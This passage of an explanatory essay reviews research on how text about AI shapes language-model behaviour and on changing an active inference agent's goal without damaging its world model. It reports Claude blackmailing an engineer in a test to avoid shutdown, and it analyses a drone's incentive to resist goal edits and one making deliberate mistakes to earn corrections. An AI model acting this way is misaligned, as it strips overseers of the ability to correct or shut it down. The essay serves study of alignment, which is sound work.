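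The second prediction depends on how earlier models influence the training of later ones. If developers train each new model to predict whatever text exists, they repeat the retraining that moved the restaurant critic's forecast towards 0.5, which doesn't reward a model for making the world predictable. For models to develop a drive to steer the world, developers would have to do something more, such as select models by their results.

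*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested the loosest version of the loop. The experimenters trained a model to show a trait, trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the first model's outputs, and repeated the process. Traits mostly did not build up from round to round. The title calls this "idempotent", which means that repeating a step changes nothing further. The experiment was many orders of magnitude smaller than the training of a full model.

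A trait can still pass from one model to another through the first model's descriptions of itself. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) started from a version of GPT-4.1 that training on unpopular aesthetic preferences had made broadly misaligned. When the researchers trained the original GPT-4.1 on this version's self-descriptions, its rate of misalignment rose slightly above that of the misaligned version. Self-descriptions from the original model had no similar effect. But models can also pick up a trait from another model's text when the text is unrelated to that trait, so the content of the self-descriptions may not be the cause.

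### Forecast, report or choice

A token's probability can mean several things, so a language model's expectations are hard to determine. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) uses the example of a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time but people write "heads" in 80% of sentences about such coins, a model that has learned to continue text should give "heads" a probability of 80%. A model that has learned to answer questions correctly should give it 100%, because guessing heads every time produces the most correct answers. Only a model trained on faithful reports of the tosses would give 60%.

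Developers train the same network for the first two jobs in turn. The first stage, pretraining, teaches it to match the frequencies of text. Later stages, together called post-training, reward it for choosing good responses. Researchers often call a model overconfident when its token probabilities exceed its rate of correct answers, which Wagner and Abend argue is a category error. The probability of giving an answer is not meant to equal the probability that the answer is right.

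To fix this, they propose asking the model to state a probability in words. The correct answer is then "60%", so a model that aims to answer well no longer has a reason to distort the probability. They acknowledge that stated probabilities are often inaccurate too, but cite evidence that these are better than token probabilities.

When a language model predicts what the assistant will do next, the token probability of an action is the rate at which the assistant will take it. A probability that the model gives in words is a separate forecast and may differ from that rate. For example, a model might output a 1% probability that it would hide a mistake, but hide 10% of its mistakes.

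Post-training doesn't erase what the model learned to expect of assistants. Wagner and Abend note that developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained probabilities. This makes post-training a form of KL control, with the pretrained model as the natural drift, so the ideal result is the pretrained probabilities reweighted by e to the power of the reward. Suppose a good response earns 3 points more than a bad one, with the penalty measured in nats. A bad response with a pretrained probability of 30% falls to 2.1%, and one that started at 5% falls to 0.26%. Where training rewards neither response, the ideal result leaves these probabilities at 30% and 5%.

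### Text about treacherous machines

What a pretrained model expects of an AI assistant depends on what people have written about AI, and much of that is alarming. Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, warned that this could make models behave badly. The argument has four steps:

1. The training text contains many AI systems that deceive people, seek power or resist being switched off.
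2. A model trained on this text learns to expect such behaviour from AI systems.
3. In use, the model predicts what an AI system will do, and the prediction is carried out.
4. So the model behaves as the text described, and the description comes true.

Some readers objected that a capable model would work out how to deceive people even if nobody had written about it. Turner replied that training on text that says AI deceives could make a model more likely to deceive, even if it already understood deception. Another reader accepted this for current models but doubted it would matter much for far more capable ones. Turner added a notice asking people to change how they train AI instead of what they write about it. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to critics who had told its writers to stop publishing scenarios of AI catastrophe.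 Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner as saying the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on about 550 billion tokens each, and varied only the text about AI. The first model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI with a list of blocked terms, which affected about 9% of the data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, in which AI systems facing difficult situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

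The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not in the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

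| Training text | Questions with matching documents | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. Training on documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned answers by six points on matching questions and not at all on new ones. The resulting model chose misaligned answers about as often as a model choosing at random, which would do so 50% of the time. The result of filtering out discussion of AI supports Turner more directly, because the rate fell on both sets of questions. But the filter also removed most of what the model could have learned about AI, and Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind.

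All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action on 34% of the matching questions, and the one with added good examples did so on 9%. The model with added bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that more examples of bad behaviour early on might make that behaviour easier for later training to target. When they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm remained after post-training.

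Good examples also worked when they came late. After post-training, a model that saw them only in the last 1% of its earlier training chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, against 13% for one that saw them throughout. An earlier forum version of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that further fine-tuning on harmless data moved models part of the way back to the rates of misaligned action they had before post-training. This fits the idea that post-training reweights a model's expectations without replacing them.

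These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the questions have the ambiguity that Wagner and Abend describe. A high probability for "deceive the developers" could mean that AI systems in the text usually do this, that the model would do it if it could, or that this looks like the answer the questioner wants. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues for an explanation of the last kind, in which models misbehave in tests to please the people testing them.

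### Why Claude turned to blackmail

The best-known case involves a larger model and a more realistic test. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that this happened mostly because post-training had failed to cover the situation, rather than because it had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the test gave it tools and let it work alone. They think that the model, without training to guide it there, treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go.

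One piece of evidence is that Claude misbehaved much more in a related test when the scenario gave the AI a different name, perhaps because the safety training was attached to the name "Claude". Another is that changing the model's expectations reduced blackmail. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories in which AI systems behave admirably, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

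Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic then told the public the original source of the behaviour was internet text that "portrays AI as evil ...". The experiments make a good case that the behaviour came from pretraining, but they don't establish that stories about evil AI caused it, because nobody removed those stories and trained the model again. Training on stories about well-behaved AI might reduce blackmail whatever caused it. The model could also have learned blackmail from the many examples in the pretraining text of people using threats to save themselves.

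*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that training on text only about people can change how an assistant behaves. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful person starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. When the training set had no such stories, the rate after insults was 0.9%.

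The assistant copied some characters more than others. In another experiment, helpful characters brought up bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters brought up crows. The assistant mostly brought up bees. When the researchers told the model to play an unhelpful character, it picked up more of such characters' habits. A model's expectations about an assistant therefore seem to draw on anyone who resembles one, and a filter that removes only text about AI would leave in most of the text about these people.

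### When the description and the behaviour come apart

If a model's goal is a prediction, contrary evidence should be able to weaken it gradually, as a cold winter weakened the creature's expectation of being warm. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found something like this in models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading runs to ships' crews. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about clerks who always hire the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice.

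In new cases where the policies conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about charter-following clerks, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read about the other clerks. So descriptions of AI clerks determined how the model acted when the examples didn't show which policy to follow. But when 164 of the examples, or 2%, showed a clerk breaking the charter to save money, the model that had read about charter-following clerks followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite the 190 million tokens of documents it had read.

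A Bayesian would expect a few clear examples to change the model's beliefs a lot. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that clerks follow the charter rather than minimise cost. If a charter-following clerk would break the rules to save money one time in ten, and a cost-minimising clerk always would, three examples of clerks breaking the rules to save money bring the odds to even. The ambiguous examples don't change the odds, however many there are.

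The model's descriptions of the charter hardly changed, however. In conversation, it could still recall the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before, even though it now usually chose the cheapest crew. A related experiment used reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task instead of examples. Some models then quoted the charter in their written reasoning and hired the cheapest crew anyway. A model can evidently retain one prediction about how clerks like itself behave while acting on another.

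This is a problem for the simple version of the self-fulfilling hypothesis, in which a model does whatever it has learned to say about AI. It may also help explain why studies disagree about how long the effects last. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear when models learned to reason, and it found no clear improvement in more realistic tests. Anthropic's improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded the same good behaviour the documents described. In the shipping experiment, the reward was the same for either motive.

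The evidence therefore supports a limited form of the worry about goals held as predictions. A model can come to act as it has learned to expect assistants to act, especially where later training gives no guidance. None of these experiments found a model acting on the world to make its predictions more accurate. On Anthropic's account, the blackmailing model was continuing a story and would have continued a different one just as readily.

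## Whether the goal can be changed without damaging the world model

An AI system's operators may need to change its goal because they chose the old one badly or because circumstances have changed. They will usually want its forecasts to stay as accurate as before. One test is to replace the goal distribution g and check that the agent's forecast for every fixed course of action stays the same.

The test has to fix the actions because an agent with a new goal will act differently and should forecast the results of doing so. Suppose the creature expects its nerve to register "cold" with probability 0.26 if it puts on the coat and 0.58 if it does nothing, and its goal g gives "fine" a probability of 0.9. We then swap the two probabilities in g, so that the creature aims for "cold". Its expected free energy becomes 1.48 for the coat and 0.67 for doing nothing, so it does nothing and should forecast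 a higher chance of "cold" than before. But its forecasts of "cold" for the two actions should still be 0.26 and 0.58.

If an agent stores its goal g separately, the goal can be changed without damaging the world model, because the agent's forecasts for fixed actions don't use g. If the agent plans by inference, it must also hold its world model fixed while it plans. An agent with an optimistic model uses its goal as one of the priors for its forecasts, so changing the goal damages the world model.

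*Active inference: demystified and compared* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment close to this test. Simulated agents crossed a frozen lake of nine squares, with a Frisbee on one of two squares and a hole on the other, and scored 100 for reaching the Frisbee. The agents had the same kind of hand-written world model but different preferences.

| Preferences | Average score | Average moves |
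|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 8.7 |
| Against the hole only | 0 | 15.0 |
| For the Frisbee only | 99.5 | 3.1 |
| For the Frisbee and against the hole | 99.5 | 3.0 |

Agents that only disliked the hole stayed away from both squares until time ran out, because either might have held it. In another test, the researchers swapped the Frisbee and the hole but kept the preferences the same. The active inference agents recovered after one episode, because their world model already included the possibility of a swap. Simple reinforcement learning agents took about 40 episodes, though the researchers acknowledge that more sophisticated ones might have done as well. Goals and beliefs could therefore change independently in this small world. But the researchers gave the preferences to new agents instead of editing existing ones, and they didn't compare the agents' forecasts.

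Even with a separate g, the goal can affect what an agent believes about its own past. Torresan and colleagues used agents that keep no record of their actions and have to infer them. The usual rule gives more probability to action sequences with lower expected free energy, so such an agent tends to believe it did whatever serves its goal. Suppose a drone has turned either left or right, its observations fit both, and sequences that begin with a left turn have an expected free energy 2.2 nats lower. The drone will be 90% sure it turned left. If we replace g with a goal that favours the right by the same margin, the drone will be 90% sure it turned right. A log of its actions would prevent this mistake.

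### Goals that have to fit the world model

Some versions of active inference use goals over both hidden states and observations, and require the two to agree. Champion, Bowman and colleagues show in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that this limits the goals a designer can write, because the link between the two goals must be the same observation rule that the agent uses for its forecasts.

The creature's nerve is right nine times out of ten. If its goal gives a normal body the probability w, the matching goal for the nerve gives "fine" the probability

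0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w.

Since w lies between 0 and 1, the result lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The highest possible goal for "fine" is therefore 0.9, which means that the body should always be normal. A goal of 0.95 would require a probability of 1.06 for a normal body and −0.06 for a chilled one. Champion and colleagues' example uses a noisier sensor that is right 60% of the time. A goal of 0.8 and 0.2 over its two readings would require probabilities of 2 and −1 for the two states.

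A designer who insisted on a goal of 0.95 could satisfy the equation by changing the observation rule so that the creature treats its nerve as right 95% of the time, but this would damage the world model. A creature that initially gives itself a 20% chance of being chilled and then feels "cold" would become 83% sure that it is chilled, when the correct figure is 69%. Conversely, if the creature learns that its nerve is right only 80% of the time, the highest possible goal for "fine" drops to 0.8, and its old goal of 0.9 becomes impossible even though nobody has edited it.

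The constraint disappears if each hidden state always produces its own distinct observation. It also doesn't affect a program that uses only one kind of goal. Champion and colleagues stress that the standard programs work. A goal over hidden states is always valid, so it is safer in this respect, but it is hard to write if a neural network has learned the states and nobody knows what they represent.

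Some older presentations of the theory also assume that an observation supports the same conclusion about hidden states under the goal as under the world model. Champion and colleagues prove that the goal over states must then equal the agent's prior beliefs about them. For example, observing "cold" raises the creature's belief that it is chilled from 20% to 69%. If its goal gave being chilled a probability of 5%, the same observation would raise that to only 32%. The two conclusions agree only if the goal also starts at 20%. Under this assumption, nobody could change the goal without changing the prior belief. More recent presentations have dropped the assumption.

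Another difficulty is that the world model can contain information that people would consider part of the goal. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) describes a common approach in which the agent prefers certain observations, such as a reward signal, and learns which states produce them, so learning what is rewarding amounts to learning the observation rule. Suppose a drone aims to receive a thank-you message and has learned that messages come from 12 Elm Street. An operator who wanted it to serve a different customer could change the address in the drone's model, but that would make the model false. The operator should instead change g to favour the other customer's message, which works only if the drone's model distinguishes between the two messages.

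### Goals learned from experience

Some agents learn their own g. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, trained a world model on random behaviour and then froze it. Their agents started with no preferences. In the version that learned preferences over states, after every episode an agent added to a tally for each state it had visited, and its next goal favoured the states with the highest tallies. On a frozen lake that never changed, the agents came to prefer a small area and stayed there. When the researchers kept rearranging the lake, the agents' preferences stayed vague and they continued to explore.

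These agents would pass the replacement test because their world model was frozen. But a new goal might not last, because it would drift towards whatever states the agent visited most, as happened to the imagined agent that ended up eating only spaghetti. To protect the new goal, the designer would have to stop the tallying. Sajid and colleagues note that preferences learned this way can conflict with objective goals, and give kleptomania as an example. Champion and colleagues leave open whether learned preferences will also fit the observation rule.

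### How the goal affects what the agent learns

A goal can also affect the world model indirectly, by determining where the agent goes and what it sees there. Torresan and colleagues showed this effect on a nine-square grid, where they trained ten agents with each of four kinds of goal for 200 episodes of five steps. The agents could see which square they were on but had to learn how their actions moved them. Of the 256 possible sequences of four moves, six led from the starting corner to the target in the opposite corner.

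The agents with a hard goal for every step did best, but they learned less about the effects of their moves because they settled on one route. Agents without intermediate goals made more mistakes but eventually found all six routes and learned a more accurate model of the grid. (The success figures of 15% and 14.2% for these agents appear to be shares of all time steps. An agent could be at the target on at most one step in five, so the figures correspond to success in roughly 75% and 71% of episodes.) Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents that explored more might cope better if something blocked a route, but they didn't test this.

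An agent can therefore pass the replacement test and still do badly with its new goal. Suppose an agent has nearly always gone right twice and then down twice, and we move its target to the bottom-left corner. Its forecasts stay the same, but the ones about going down from the start are poor, which didn't matter with the old target. An operator who expects to change an agent's goal has a reason to let it explore more widely than its first goal requires.

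The goal can also make unfamiliar plans look better than they are. Suppose a hard goal gives the target square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A plan that is certain to end on a wrong square has a KL divergence of 4.61 nats from this goal. A plan the agent has hardly tried, and that could end on any of the nine squares with equal probability, has a divergence of only 1.91 nats. The agent prefers the plan it has hardly tried to the one it knows will fail. Torresan and colleagues trace some of their agents' failures to this effect, including a sharp drop in success around the 50th episode. Softer goals reduce the effect, but it also makes agents try neglected moves and learn what those moves do.

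If the goal is replaced in one of two copies of an agent, the copies will collect different data, and their world models will diverge even if both learn correctly. A fair test of whether the replacement damaged the world model should therefore compare the copies' forecasts immediately, or give both copies the same observations to learn from.

### Reading the goal back from behaviour

Without inspecting g and the world model directly, people cannot in general tell from the agent's behaviour whether an edit changed only the goal, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of belief and goal.

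Suppose we ignore the information term and the creature chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(−score). It believes the coat raises the chance of "fine" by 0.32, and its goal makes "fine" 2.20 nats less surprising than "cold". Multiplying the two gives the coat an advantage of 0.70 nats, so the creature wears it on 67% of mornings. A second creature believes the coat raises the chance of "fine" by only 0.16, but its goal gives "fine" a probability of 0.988, which makes the gap in surprise 4.39 nats. The product is again 0.70 nats, so the second creature also wears the coat on 67% of mornings.

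More explanations fit an agent's behaviour if the agent might also be bad at getting what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) separates a person's behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Someone who always wears a coat might want to be warm and be good at achieving that, or might want to be cold and consistently choose the worst way to achieve it. Both explanations fit the behaviour perfectly, and according to the paper, choosing the simplest isn't enough to find the right one.

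Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, has a related problem even if the observer knows exactly how the world works. Suppose we reward the creature for entering a room and subtract the same amount, adjusted for any delay, when it leaves. The two changes cancel out, so its behaviour stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem for agents that choose probabilistically in a standard way. If the observer knows how the world works and how such an agent discounts the future, adjustments of this kind are the only ambiguity left in its rewards.

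That can still leave very different explanations. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of an agent's own choice probabilities is always a reward that explains its behaviour. For the creature, this reward is −0.40 for wearing the coat and −1.11 for leaving it off, and temperature plays no part in it. If the coat got soaked, a creature that wanted to be warm and knew that wet coats don't help would stop wearing it, but one that wanted to wear coats would keep it on.

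Observers can narrow down the goal by watching an agent in different circumstances. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers two agents that pursue the same reward but face different worlds or discount the future differently. In a model with quadratic rewards, comparing the two agents can identify the reward up to a constant if their situations differ in the right way.

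Another option is to assume that the agent's beliefs are accurate. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if this assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. For example, if a delivery drone left pizzas on a highway because its map was wrong, an observer who assumed the map was correct might conclude that the drone's goal was to leave them there.

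Conversely, we can assume that we know the goal and infer the beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes research on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. Researchers could use where the players serve to estimate how the players think serve direction affects their chances.

### Recovering the world model when the goal is known

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a general theorem of this kind, which Levine illustrates with an agent choosing between two treatments. In a numerical version, drug B cures half of all patients, while drug A works only in patients with a certain hidden trait. An experimenter sets the share of patients with the trait and tells the agent what it is. As this share rises, the agent switches from B to A at 62.5%. If it cares only about curing patients and knows how well B works, it must believe that A cures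 80% of patients with the trait, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

The proof repeats this trick for each variable in turn. The experimenter can change variables in the environment or hide some of them from the agent, and the agent knows which change is in force. If the agent always chooses nearly as well as possible, the experimenter can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility, or an exact one if the agent always chooses optimally. The theorem covers almost all environments that meet some regularity conditions, but it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the variables that affect the utility. It also doesn't establish whether or how the agent represents this model internally.

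The result depends on knowing the goal. An agent would also switch at 62.5% if it believed drug A always worked but, because of side effects, valued a cure by A 80% as much as a cure by B.

A later theorem by Richens, Everitt and David Abel is more directly relevant to changing goals. It shows that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its behaviour reveals how the world responds to its actions. The error in the model recovered from that behaviour shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of sub-goals in a sequence, so going from 25 to 100 sub-goals halves it. An agent that stays competent through many changes of goal must therefore have an accurate world model, at least in the sense that someone could extract one from its behaviour. Operators could test an agent by giving it known goals and checking whether its behaviour always implies the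 same model. This test couldn't separate goal from belief if the agent didn't adopt the goals they gave it.

The same ambiguity affects agents that learn their goals by watching people. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) proposes learning g from the behaviour of experts and treats this as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Such an agent could mistake an expert's false belief for an unusual preference.

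### Proposals for safer agents

*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes building active inference agents from language models. Their beliefs about the world and their preferences would be written in separate, ordinary sentences that people could read and update. Higher-level agents would pass preferences down to lower-level ones, with human values at the top of the hierarchy.

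Separate sentences give less protection than separate tables, because the same language model would read all of them and any of the text could affect its forecasts. A model that had just read "parcels must arrive undamaged" might forecast fewer broken parcels. The replacement test could measure this, but Wen reports no experiments. The sentences might also fail to control the agent. In Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment, for instance, models still said they preferred rules to profit after they had mostly stopped following the rules.

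Wen describes the framework as conceptual and its predictions as hypothetical. Wen proposes measuring how well agents respond to correction during a task, and how far their preferences drift from the original constraints. These measures could conflict if a correction changed one of the constraints, because an agent that refused the correction would do badly on the first measure and well on the second. When an agent's errors stop falling, a higher-level agent would create a new agent with different preferences and different initial beliefs. Changing both at once would make it harder to tell which change had affected the agent's behaviour.

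Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, take nearly the opposite approach. They hold that an agent's world model supplies its preferences, or in their words, "expectations are preferences". If this is literally true of an agent, replacing its goal changes its world model, so the agent fails the test. They propose that an AI system should learn other people's world models, find their preferences there, and act to fulfil them.

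One proposal defines a person's well-being as the logarithm of the probability that the person's model gives to what happens, so harm is the same as surprise. If a patient is 90% sure of being in pain tomorrow, a pain-free day then counts as more harmful (2.30 nats) than a painful one (0.11 nats). To avoid this, the AI system would have to use a model of what the patient hopes for instead of what the patient expects. It would then have to distinguish hopes from expectations by watching the patient's behaviour, which brings back the problem of inferring both at once.

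As an illustration, Da Costa and colleagues sketch a mathematical version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The designer gives the robot a preference for low harm to people, and the robot learns its other preferences. It would learn to obey orders, because disobedience surprises people, and it might learn to protect itself so it could keep helping. But it would override explicit orders if it judged that this would benefit people. They conclude that people should limit what such a robot can do until it has a superhuman understanding of what benefits them.

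The paper cites AXIOM, a separate system that learned to master arcade games within 10,000 steps, as evidence that parts of the proposed approach are practical. This result supports the claim that agents can learn useful world models efficiently. It isn't evidence about alignment, because the proposal also requires agents that can represent others whose models differ from their own, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has developed this ability yet.

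### Whether an agent would resist the change

A robot that overrides orders might also try to prevent people from editing its goal. Suppose a drone's goal gives "on time" a probability of 0.9, and an operator plans to replace it with a goal that will make the drone wait for safety inspections, so that only 20% of its parcels arrive on time. Measured against the present goal, the expected surprise is 1.86 nats per parcel after the edit, but 0.11 if the drone keeps its goal and is always on time. A drone that minimises expected surprise therefore has a reason to prevent the edit if doing so adds less than about 1.76 nats of expected surprise per parcel. This reason comes from the late parcels, so the drone doesn't have to value the goal itself. If the present goal gave late delivery a probability of only one in a million, the gap would be 11 nats.

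This reasoning applies only if the drone's world model includes the edit and its effect on later deliveries. The drone must also plan far enough ahead, be able to influence whether the edit happens, and judge the later deliveries by its present goal. The simulated agents described above meet hardly any of these conditions. Torresan and colleagues' agents, for example, planned at most four moves ahead on a nine-square grid, and their goals were not part of the world they modelled. So although nobody has seen such agents resist an edit, that is no evidence about more capable ones.

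Wen argues that the drive to minimise surprise promotes corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. But this depends on which distribution we measure surprise against. The drone's goal covers only punctuality, so a correction that makes parcels late increases surprise and gives the drone a reason to resist. Wen also predicts that self-preservation will emerge in these agents, and recommends watching for survival strategies in agents about to be phased out.

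A designer could try to remove the drone's incentive to resist edits to its goal by leaving those edits out of its world model. The drone would then have no reason to resist, but its forecasts of its own future would be wrong, and it might learn about edits from experience. The designer could instead score the drone's plans only up to the moment of an edit, but the drone might then seek an edit for the same reason that it might prefer to be switched off.

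The designer could also set the score for the period after the edit to what the drone would have expected to score without the edit. The drone would then gain nothing by preventing or causing the edit. But it would also have no reason to keep the editing system working, so it wouldn't use even a little battery to repair the radio link through which the operator sends a new goal.

A designer could instead include corrections in g, so that the drone expects to receive and accept them. But if g gave being corrected a probability of 0.1, a drone that tries to match g would treat this as a quota and might make mistakes on purpose to get enough corrections.
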